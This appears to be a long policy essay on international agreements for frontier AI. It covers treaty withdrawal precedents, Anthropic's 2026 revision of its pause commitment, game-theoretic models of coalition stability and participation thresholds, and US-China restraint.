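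Sensitive evaluation results are the exception, because a state that has promised to share dangerous information with one group and promised another to keep it secret cannot keep both promises, however well the secretariats coordinate. Two reporting deadlines, by contrast, are only an irritation. Governments should agree on a single set of rules about who may see such results before they write either promise into a treaty.

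## How do parties decide whether to stay in the older agreement?

A government or developer that joins a successor agreement must often decide whether to keep an older promise that is still in effect. Others face the same decision when no successor is planned, because a rival outside the agreement is gaining ground or another member has cheated. The clearest example in frontier AI is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to rewrite its own promise to pause, for much the same reason that several governments gave for leaving arms treaties.

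### What a member stands to lose

A state that leaves an agreement may lose only some of its benefits. A state that quits a climate treaty can free ride, meaning it still benefits from the remaining members' emissions cuts without making its own. A state that quits a trade agreement may lose its low tariffs within months. A member acting only in its own interest has to weigh the benefits it would lose, and any other disadvantages of leaving, against the burden of complying. The balance can change as other members join or leave.

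Suppose ten developers agree to warn each other about attacks on their models. Compliance costs each of them $10 million a year, and the warnings from each fellow member are worth $2 million a year. Each member therefore receives $18 million in warnings, for a net gain of $8 million. Then five members leave. Each remaining member now receives only $8 million in warnings, so staying loses it $2 million a year. If leaving costs a one-off $5 million in lost customers and staff, leaving saves money only if the agreement has more than two and a half years left to run. A member that expects a better successor within two years should stay, because it would lose less than by leaving.

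If the developers published their warnings instead, a company could leave the agreement and still read them. It would save $10 million a year and recover the cost of leaving in six months, even if all nine partners stayed.

Nobody has figures this neat for a real agreement, and governments also think about alliances, elections and the example they set.

### Notice periods and duties that survive

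A treaty's exit clause usually sets how long a member must wait to leave after giving notice. The four treaties in this section had quite different terms.

| Treaty | Notice | Further condition |
|---|---|---|
| GATT 1947 (trade) | 60 days for governments that applied it provisionally, as the main members did | None |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | One year | A party must first have belonged for three years |
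| INF Treaty (missiles) | Six months | The party must describe the "extraordinary events" that endanger its supreme interests |
| Ottawa Convention (landmines) | Six months | Withdrawal cannot take effect while the party is in an armed conflict |

A notice period gives the other members time to offer concessions or prepare for the departure. The landmine convention goes further by preventing a state from completing its withdrawal during an armed conflict, when it most wants to leave. Ukraine, at war with Russia, could not withdraw in 2025, so it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. Several other parties objected that the text does not allow suspension.

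Some duties also continue after a state leaves. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that withdraws normally keeps any obligation that arose while it was a party. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in March 2019. Six years later, police there arrested the former president, Rodrigo Duterte, on the court's warrant over killings that allegedly took place while the country was a member. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing foreign investments for twenty years after a state leaves. Italy left in 2016, and a British oil company brought a claim against it the following year.

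A treaty on frontier AI would need similar clauses. A state could read other members' test results and then leave, or keep advanced chips it had acquired as a member. After leaving, it should still have to keep the results secret and report accidents with models its developers trained while it was a member.

### Leaving GATT to bring others into the WTO

In the 1970s, governments negotiated additional trade codes on subjects such as subsidies and product standards, and each GATT member could accept or refuse each code. Most developing countries refused most of the codes but kept their existing rights under GATT, including the right to the best tariff terms that each other member gave any country.

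In the next round of talks, from 1986 to 1994, the United States and the European Community wanted developing countries to protect foreign patents and open their markets in services. Many of those countries were reluctant, so membership in the new World Trade Organization came with a single package of agreements. Pauwelyn (2005), in *The Transformation of World Trade*, notes that all but two of the more than thirty agreements bind every member.

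A reluctant government could have declined the single package and carried on under GATT 1947, so the Americans and Europeans left that agreement as they joined the WTO. A country that refused the package would then have lost its guaranteed tariff treatment in the world's two largest markets. Some American officials called the plan "the power play". GATT's members also agreed in December 1994 to end the old agreement a year after the WTO opened, and nearly all of them joined the WTO.

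Every government consented to this, at least formally. Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power* (2002) distinguishes bargaining under the rules, which tends to benefit all sides about equally, from bargaining in which powerful states use leverage from outside the rules. The second kind produces lopsided outcomes and may leave some states worse off than before. Steinberg found that governments had started trade rounds with the first kind and finished them with the second. A developing country could reasonably prefer GATT 1947 to the WTO and still join the WTO, because the old agreement was no longer available in the form it had known.

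Like the Berne safeguard, this method works only for members that have a benefit to withdraw. If OpenAI and Google renounced the Seoul commitments, Zhipu would lose nothing, because signing gave it no access to the two companies' markets, technology or private warnings.

### Leaving Kyoto, or staying without a target

The Kyoto Protocol required Canada to hold its average emissions in 2008–2012 to 6 percent below their 1990 level. By 2011 they were well above that level. A party that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30 percent penalty. Canada gave notice of withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister, Peter Kent, put the cost of meeting the target at about C$14 billion and argued that an agreement that did not limit the two largest emitters, China and the United States, could not work.

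Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended, so Canada was never held to account for missing its target. Kent's point about the outsiders was true, but it does not explain the timing. Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002 even though President Bush had rejected it in 2001 and China had never had a target. The main change by 2011 was how much Canada would have to pay to comply.

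Japan and Russia made the same complaint about China and the United States but remained parties, without taking targets for the second period. Staying let them keep their seats at the meetings and avoid the criticism that Canada received. Japan had a voluntary target for 2020 of 25 percent below its 1990 emissions, but in November 2013 it replaced this with a target about 3 percent above the 1990 level. Much of the change was due to Japan shutting down its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, but a binding target would at least have made the change harder.

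Developers have a similar way out of the Seoul commitments, since they can weaken their safety frameworks and stay on the list of signatories.

### Missiles, landmines and states that never joined

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States formally accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. After more than four years of fruitless talks, the United States suspended the treaty in February 2019 and gave six months' notice of its withdrawal, which took effect on 2 August. The official reason was the Russian breach, a finding that the NATO allies supported. President Trump had also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range.

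It is hard to say how much each reason contributed. Each made the treaty less valuable to the United States, because American forces were giving up a weapon that both of their main rivals could deploy. Leaving solved that problem, and the Pentagon tested a missile of the formerly banned type within three weeks. Leaving did not lead to a successor treaty, because China refused American invitations to three-way talks. Joining would have protected China from only one consequence of the American exit, new American missiles in Asia, and the Chinese government evidently preferred to live with those.

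The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, are a simpler case because nobody accused another party of cheating. More than 160 states had joined the convention, but Russia had not. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly recommended leaving, and Finland announced similar plans two weeks later. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. All five states border Russia, and their governments argued that the invasion of Ukraine had changed the threat and that their soldiers should not go without a weapon that Russia, the likely attacker, used freely.

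Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the convention. Its government worried that departures would weaken the stigma against mines everywhere. So a dangerous outsider does not by itself determine whether a state stays, even among neighbouring allies. The convention also had lasting effects in the states that left. Leaving did not restore the roughly one million mines that Finland had destroyed after joining in 2012.

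These cases resemble competition between developers in one respect, since a developer with strict safeguards may fall behind one with none. But while a minefield might protect Finland from Russia, dropping safeguards does not protect a developer from a competitor's dangerous model. It only lets the developer move faster, and it leaves the public facing two careless developers. Military intelligence can also usually find out roughly what weapons a neighbour has, whereas a developer often has to guess what safeguards its competitors use internally and has a commercial motive to guess that they use few.

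### What studies of withdrawal find

Formal exits are fairly rare, though more common than many international lawyers had assumed. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted roughly 1,550 withdrawals from about 5,400 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or fewer than one for every three treaties. Helfer argued that states use exit, or the threat of it, to gain influence over an agreement or to help set up a rival one. GATT 1947 is a good example of exit being used to help set up a rival agreement.

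*Hello, Goodbye* (2019), by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, covers 493 international organisations since 1945 and about 200 withdrawals. Withdrawal was more likely when a state's foreign-policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, when other states had already left, and when the organisation had fewer democracies among its members. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no support for the common belief that nationalist governments are behind most exits.

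The link between earlier and later departures matters most for AI. The five exits from the landmine treaty came after the period the study covers, but they follow the same pattern. Four governments announced together that they intended to leave, and a fifth soon followed. A government that leaves with others takes less of the blame. But the study can't establish that one exit causes the next, because the same outside threat may drive several states out at once, as Russia did in the landmine case.

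Neither dataset would count Japan's conduct under Kyoto as a withdrawal. Both cover states, which have to give notice when they leave, so the datasets probably understate how often a party just stops doing what it agreed to do. Companies that abandon voluntary pledges are likely to do so this way most of the time.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, each with matching safeguards, and promised to pause training or deployment if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic already had a safety framework when sixteen developers promised in Seoul to publish them.

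Anthropic replaced its earlier policy on 24 February 2026. In an appendix on competitors, the new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to delaying a model, subject to two conditions. The model must be "highly capable", which roughly means that it could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields. Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. If both conditions hold and the company can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will hold the model back "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

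Anthropic also promises to match its competitors, and to delay if necessary, when it has strong evidence that all those with highly capable models have contained the risk. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* contains no promise to delay in the remaining and most likely case, where several developers are close together and at least one has weak safeguards. By July 2026, version 3.4 of the policy included an assurance that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, which leaves the decision entirely with Anthropic.

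The main reason Anthropic gives in the policy's introduction is the same one Finland and Poland gave. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do useful safety research. An executive told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

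When Anthropic (2026) announced the change, it also described practical difficulties. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. It also said that the American government had shown little interest in safety rules, and that no company could alone meet the strictest security standard, which was meant to stop theft by the most capable states. Williams and Freund add that a company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a strong incentive not to declare it.

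The old promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version made one for an extreme emergency, and the 2024 version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have had to admit the overall danger publicly and press the American government to act. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if other developers were lax. It now starts from a lower level and will go higher only if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

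Critics mostly accepted that the old policy was unworkable but objected to how Anthropic had used it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thought it better to abandon a promise openly than to break it quietly later, but argued that the company should still lose some trust. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Habryka believes these assurances won Anthropic social approval that it would not otherwise have had. Mowshowitz also expected the company's reasoning to make other developers less willing to accept sacrifices of their own.

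This objection is stronger than the defence that the policy was always open to revision. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later led the work on the new version, compared such commitments to a minimum viable product, a rough first release that a company tries out and improves. Anyone who read the policy that way had little reason to feel betrayed in 2026. But if the employees described the policy as Habryka says, many people outside the company had heard something much firmer.

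### The delay of November 2026

Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back a model anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put off training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes a six-week delay to the public release. The essay mentions postponed releases, but apparently as separate events. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) is the clearest account. It reports that pretraining, the long first stage of training, moves from November to January while smaller-scale research continues.

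Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a developer can pause without having promised to, but it isn't evidence of much more. The delay is short, the continuing research will recover some of the lost time, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. One morning's trading is weak evidence of the eventual cost, but this was clearly not the ruinous pause the company had feared when it rewrote the policy. Mowshowitz had said in the spring that he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious cost. This delay probably doesn't meet that condition, unless Anthropic extends it in January, as it has said it may.

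In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the delay, Amodei (2026) rejects a general halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This sounds like the old promise without the condition about competitors, but it has no threshold, and only Anthropic would decide when it applied.

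### When a weak pledge is worth keeping

Williams and Freund compare three options Anthropic had. It could keep the promise and actually pause, at the risk of falling behind; keep the promise but use the exception, which would have tempted it to understate how much danger its own model added; or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, although their first reaction to the new policy was negative and they still think it makes deployment of a dangerous model more likely.

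Their comparison leaves out a fourth option, in which Anthropic kept the old promise and its exception but required an outside body to confirm that a competitor really was about to pass the threshold without equivalent safeguards. Strict safeguards would have remained the starting point, and the company would not have made that judgement itself. Finding a suitable outside body would have been difficult in February. By November, according to Johnson, evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture were working inside the company, so finding one looks more feasible now. The evaluators' access may be narrower than promised, though. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) complains that developers have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they offered, because they want to protect their intellectual property.

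A weak pledge can still change what a developer does before it faces the hard decision. By Anthropic's own account, its old policy pushed it to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons. It put the corresponding safeguards into effect in May 2025. The non-binding goals that replaced parts of the policy have also had some effect. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological-weapons filters on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. Anthropic could do both without stopping work on its models, so we can't infer from them how it would behave if a promise required it to stop.

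A pledge does harm when people rely on it and the developer does not intend to keep it. A legislator may decide that a law can wait because the companies have already agreed to pause, or an engineer may take a job because of that agreement. Such a pledge can be worse than none, and a developer that no longer means to honour it should withdraw it or rewrite it in public. If the developer will still do part of what it promised, and outsiders can see which part, keeping the pledge is better than having none.

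The Seoul commitments partly meet this test. The duty to publish a safety framework has produced documents that outsiders can read and criticise, and critics of Anthropic's new policy could hardly have made their case without the old one to compare it with. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks are too high is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy, because the promise contains no exception for a developer whose competitors are careless. Anthropic could reply that signatories set their own thresholds, but a threshold gives the public little protection if the developer raises it whenever a rival ignores it.

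The signatories should stay in the Seoul commitments. Membership requires very little of them, and Seoul is the only one of the four main texts that a leading Chinese developer has signed. If a large developer formally left, others would find it easier to follow. Signatories should say publicly which promises they still intend to keep, and add a notice period for any change. Anthropic's new policy took effect the day the company announced it, and its rules for future revisions require no advance notice. Canada, by contrast, had to wait a year to leave the Kyoto Protocol. Even ninety days would give regulators, customers and staff a chance to object before a developer dropped a promise.

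## How many developers must join before an agreement works?

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because it expected competitors to carry on if it paused. It might have kept the promise if enough of them had accepted the same rule. How many would have been enough depends on how much the rule burdens the developers that accept it and on what a developer gains or loses by staying outside it.

### Free riding and stable coalitions

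Restraint by one developer also helps its competitors. If a company guards its model weights well, thieves can't use them to attack its rivals' customers, and the rivals pay nothing for this protection. Economists have studied this kind of free riding in environmental treaties for decades.

No outside authority can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore studies agreements that hold only because each country prefers to stay in. Such an agreement needs a stable coalition. A coalition of k members is stable if no member would do better by leaving the other k − 1, and no outsider would do better by joining to make k + 1.

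Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can do little better than no agreement. More than thirty years later, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) still attributes the small coalitions that most models predict to free riding. Frontier AI has few leading developers, which ought to help but does not guarantee full cooperation. In Barrett (1998), *A Theory of International Co-operation*, the number of countries that can sustain full cooperation depends on the problem, and ranges from fewer than three to at least 200.

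A long list of members can also mean that membership requires very little. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must get countries to join, get them to comply and require deep cuts at the same time. Nearly every state had joined the UN's 1992 climate convention, and compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anyone to cut emissions. Low requirements may also partly explain the wide membership of the Seoul commitments, which let each developer set its own thresholds.

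### An example with five developers

Suppose there are five developers, and each member loses 3 by keeping the rules. Each member's restraint gives every developer, inside or outside the agreement, a benefit of 1. If all five keep the rules, each gains 5 and loses 3, which leaves 2. If none does, each gets 0, so all five would prefer full membership to no agreement. But a developer that joins adds only 1 to its own benefits and loses 3. Because each developer is therefore 2 better off outside, whatever the others do, none joins without penalties.

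Now suppose members refuse to deal with outsiders, for instance by not selling them chips, and each member's refusal lowers an outsider's result by 0.8. The table shows how a developer's result depends on how many others have joined. The last column is for a developer that makes its own chips and loses only 0.4 per member.

| Others already in | Joins | Stays out, no penalty | Stays out, loses 0.8 per member | Stays out, loses 0.4 per member |
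|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

With a penalty of 0.8, a developer does better by joining once three others have joined, because it gets 1 inside the agreement and 0.6 outside. No member of a coalition of four would therefore gain by leaving. The fifth developer would get 2 by joining and 0.8 by staying out, so it joins too.

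A developer does better by staying out when fewer than three others have joined, so the first developers to sign would lose by it. A participation threshold solves this. If the rules bind nobody until four developers have joined, none of them risks giving up 3 while only one or two others do the same.

The developer with its own chips stays out because it gets 2.4 that way, more than the 2 it would get by joining. The four members get only 1 each, but they keep the agreement because each would lose by leaving. To bring in the fifth developer, they would have to raise its loss above 0.5 per member or make joining more attractive.

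A threshold of four could start an agreement even without penalties. When three developers have joined, the fourth gets 1 if it signs and 0 if it refuses, because its refusal stops the agreement from taking effect. But each developer would rather be the fifth, which stays out and gets 4. And once the agreement is in force, a member that leaves raises its payoff from 1 to 3 if the others carry on. Treaty parties normally carry on, since departures alone do not end a treaty. So a threshold can get an agreement started, but members need some other reason to stay.

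Raising the threshold to five would make every developer indispensable, but this solves the problem only if the other four would carry out their threat to abandon the agreement when one stays out. They gain 1 each by going ahead without the holdout and nothing by abandoning the agreement, so a shrewd holdout will expect them to go ahead. One of Barrett's two models from 1994 excludes threats of this kind by requiring that the agreement be "renegotiation-proof", so that members never have a reason to drop a punishment they have announced.

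### What the example leaves out

Real developers differ in importance, unlike the five in this example. Suppose the fifth developer leads the field, so that its restraint is worth 3 to each developer, while the restraint of each of the others is worth only 0.5. The total is still 5, but if the leader stays out, each of the four members gets 2 in benefits and gives up 3. They would do better with no agreement, even though every small developer had joined.

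A similar problem arises in models with unequal countries. In a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, reviewed in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, large coalitions were stable only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. Likewise, an AI agreement could have dozens of signatories but almost no effect if none of them has a frontier developer.

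The example also assumes that everyone knows the numbers. In practice, a developer has to guess how much a safety rule will slow it down and whether it could replace the chips it would lose. If it thinks the penalty is 0.4 when it is 0.8, it will stay out even though joining would have been better for it. Members also can't be sure that the others are keeping the rules.

The example changes most if one careless developer could cause a disaster that harms all five, because four careful ones may then achieve very little. Suppose each developer gets 5 if all of them keep the rules and 0 otherwise, and joining takes 3 from each member. The last to join then gains 2 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it joins even if there is no penalty for staying out. But this works only if the last developer believes in the danger. If it doesn't, the other four lose 3 each and get nothing back.

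The number of developers that must join depends on the rule, so one threshold may not suit every part of an agreement. Better protection against theft helps somewhat even if only one company adopts it, but a limit on building a model that nobody can control may fail if a single developer stays outside.

### Thresholds in three treaties

Treaties have set their participation thresholds in quite different ways.

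| Treaty | Condition for taking effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | At least 11 ratifications, from parties with two-thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled chemicals in 1986 | In force on 1 January 1989, the earliest date the text allowed |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | At least 55 parties, with at least 55 percent of world greenhouse-gas emissions | In force on 4 November 2016, less than eleven months after its adoption |
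| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Ratification by all 44 states named in an annex | Not in force after thirty years |

The Montreal and Paris thresholds both require a number of parties and a share of global consumption or emissions, so many small states could not bring either treaty into force alone. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with non-parties, much like the refusal to deal in the example. The United States and China together accounted for nearly two-fifths of the emissions counted toward the Paris threshold, and their joint ratification in September 2016 brought it within reach. The Paris Agreement remains in force even though the United States has since left it twice.

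The test-ban negotiators wanted every state with significant nuclear technology to join, so the treaty can take effect only once 44 named states with nuclear power or research reactors have ratified it. Most have, but any one holdout can block the treaty for all the others. The holdouts include the United States and China, which signed without ratifying; India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed; and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some influence. Its preparatory organisation runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations, and in the quarter-century after India and Pakistan tested in 1998, only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear explosion.

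Even a percentage threshold can give one state a veto. The Kyoto Protocol required ratification by industrialised countries with 55 percent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States produced about 36 percent of those emissions and Russia about 17 percent, so once the United States refused to ratify, the protocol could not take effect without Russia. According to Barrett, Canada and Japan also used their position to insist on generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and soils before they would ratify, which raised participation but weakened the treaty. Barrett concludes that making Kyoto's limits depend on wide ratification had little effect on what countries did.

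### States, developers or computing power

Five states could bring the Council of Europe's AI convention into force even if none of them had a frontier developer. That threshold does no harm in a convention about general principles, but it would be a poor one for limits on frontier models.

A voluntary pledge could count developers and take effect only when, say, six named companies had signed. This seems more direct than counting states, since developers train the models. But only states can ratify a treaty, and a list of companies goes out of date quickly. Few people outside China had heard of DeepSeek before its models drew worldwide attention in January 2025. Companies also merge and split, and a developer that didn't like the rules could move its research into a new subsidiary.

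The closest equivalent to chemical consumption or emissions is computing power. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* points out that data centres and their power supplies are visible physical infrastructure. But computing power is a seriously flawed measure of participation, because a threshold of 55 percent, or even 90, could be met without China, although Chinese developers are only about half a year behind. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. That is about 94 percent of the two countries' combined total.

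A measure based on 1986 consumption also worked because the use of ozone-damaging chemicals changed slowly. But shares of computing power can change within a year, and a company in one country may own chips that are located in a second and rented by a developer from a third. War on the Rocks notes that even a deal between the United States and China would depend on other states that host chips and cloud services.

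A treaty that sets binding limits on frontier models should enter into force only once the United States and China have ratified it and its members together hold a large share of the world's advanced computing power. The two states are home to eight of the nine developers compared earlier, and the computing requirement would bring in the other host countries. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also starts with these two states, which would form its first executive council and approve inspections. Requiring both to ratify would give each a veto over entry into force, as the test-ban treaty does for the states it names. To avoid that treaty's thirty-year wait, negotiators could allow the states that had ratified by a set date to bring the new one into force among themselves.

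Such a strict threshold makes sense only for rules that put members at a disadvantage to outsiders. Incident reporting and protection against theft can begin with whichever developers are willing.

### How much time an incomplete agreement buys

If the leading developers hold back and the others don't, the others catch up. How soon depends on how far behind they are. 80,000 Hours reports that, across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. It also quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who put the American lead at "six to nine months".

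Open-weight models, which anyone can download, may be closer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that they were on average about three months behind the best models of any kind. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months. Estimates differ partly because they use different tests. A model can also do well on a test without being equally useful in practice. Both estimates are about a year old, and the gap may have changed.

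Without China, an agreement can delay the frontier by roughly the length of the Chinese lag, or six and a half months. If every American developer stopped improving its models today and Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, the Chinese would catch up in that time. Spreading the slowdown over a longer period would not increase the total delay. If the Americans slowed to half speed, the Chinese would take thirteen months to catch up, but the best models would still be six and a half months behind where they would otherwise have been. Anthropic's six-week pause would account for about a fifth of the possible delay.

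The real limit could be longer. Chinese developers learn from American models and rely on American chips, so they would probably advance more slowly without American developers to follow. But if one large American developer stayed outside the agreement, the limit would be much shorter, since the leading American companies often release comparable models within weeks or a few months of each other.

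Half a year would be long enough to repair many of the software flaws that a new model can find, before attackers have a model as good, but too short to conclude a treaty. Even the Paris Agreement, which was unusually quick, took longer than the Chinese lag to come into force after its adoption, and that followed years of negotiation. An incomplete agreement is therefore unlikely to last until a complete one replaces it, so it would have to be useful on its own.

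### Pacing on condition that others do the same

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed that developers slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the first of his two essays on the subject. His proposal had three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on pace, and global cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed on the need to pace and said his company would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but is not reported to have promised anything. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down and cited Meta's own delay of a model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch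 Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

This is conditional cooperation, in which each participant acts on the understanding that others will too. But so far the developers have matched each other only on the least burdensome step. In the five-developer example, a measure whose burden on a company is less than 1 is worth adopting even if nobody else does. Embedded evaluators may well be such a measure, because they reassure customers and regulators and don't stop the company from training models. Slowing down is more like the measure with a burden of 3, and no developer has offered to match another's slowdown.

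Barrett finds the record of conditional offers in climate policy discouraging. In 1992, the European Community offered to introduce a carbon and energy tax if the other rich countries did the same. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto conference, it offered a 15 percent emissions cut on similar terms. The others refused again, and it settled for 8 percent. Developers have an advantage over those governments because there are fewer of them, and evaluators inside each company could confirm to its rivals that it had slowed down. But the evaluators would need much better access than Mowshowitz says they have had so far.

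Amodei's proposal also depends on China. He wrote that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". He wants to make that lead as large as possible, so that American companies have room to slow down. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also favour a longer American lead, to buy time for managing risks and strengthen the American position in negotiations. But they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its disadvantages.

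Nobody has said how long the lead would have to be. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington, none of whom had a clear answer. Qian thinks that fear of losing to China, more than any measured gap, drives the demand for a larger lead, and that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, because opponents of regulation can always say the lead is still too short if no length has been set.

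Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any pacing deal that would keep it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade if it refuses. A longer American lead would give American developers more time to slow down alone, but it would also make a deal that froze the lead less acceptable to China.

### Is restraint rational for the United States and China?

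Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), argues that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits.

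Their opponents think that whoever holds back in the race will lose. *Ninguém freia sozinho* (2026), a column in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes the developers' position as a prisoner's dilemma. A company that slows down alone loses customers, staff and investment, perhaps for good, so speeding up is the better choice whatever its rivals do. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development* applies the same reasoning to states, and notes that President Trump rejected Altman's and Amodei's calls for international cooperation when he addressed the UN General Assembly in September.

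Others think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong comparison. In a January 2026 essay in Fortune, Boris Babic and Brian Wong liken the competition to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter should go after the stag only if he trusts the others to join him. In the five-developer table, the column without penalties is a prisoner's dilemma and the column with a loss of 0.8 is a stag hunt. The disagreement is therefore largely about what a state would gain by racing while the other held back.

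*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives a formula for this. Winning the race safely is worth 1 to the leading country. If its rival pauses, the leader should also pause when

C ≥ W × L × (1 − 1/b) ÷ (1 − s) − 1

Here C is the cost of a catastrophe, W is what the leader would lose by coming second, L is its chance of coming second if both pause, b is the factor by which racing alone multiplies its odds of winning, and s is the chance that racing ends safely. (The paper writes b as an exponential.)

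Suppose, for illustration, that W is 1, L is 0.3 and b is 2, and that racing has a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader should then pause if the harm from a catastrophe would be at least 0.5, half the value of winning. If the chance of catastrophe is only 1 percent, the harm would have to be at least 14 times the value of winning to justify a pause. Two governments could therefore accept the same formula and choose opposite policies because they disagree about how dangerous the technology is.

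In the same model, if the rival races anyway, the harm from a catastrophe must be greater before the leader should pause. With a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 1.7. A government could therefore sensibly refuse to pause alone but agree to pause with its rival.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China. In a single round, the two countries sabotage each other, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game, or adding powerful new weapons and pre-emptive strikes, makes the competition worse. But conditions for cooperation can emerge once the model includes growing risks of misuse and loss of control that threaten both countries.

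Writers also disagree about whether a close race helps an agreement. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argued in Lawfare in March 2025 that a truce makes more sense the closer the competition is, because it preserves the balance of power. In the formula, however, a close race raises L, which makes pausing less attractive to the leader. If L rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the required cost of catastrophe rises from 0.5 to 1.5. Both claims can hold, because a close race makes it easier to design a truce that both sides could accept but also gives the leader more reason to break it.

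Mutual restraint can be best for both states and still fail to happen, because each state controls only its own actions. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. Martin and Kelly's case therefore depends heavily on the verification they describe in their second part.

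*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines how much monitoring would be enough. Monitoring has to catch cheats often enough to deter them without being so burdensome that a state would rather have no agreement. In the paper's numerical example, states will accept monitoring that would catch a secret project about once every eighteen months on average. By the paper's formula, this level of monitoring deters cheating only if a secret project needs at least seven months to succeed. Faster chips or better training methods could shorten that time, so an agreement that worked when states signed it could become unenforceable.

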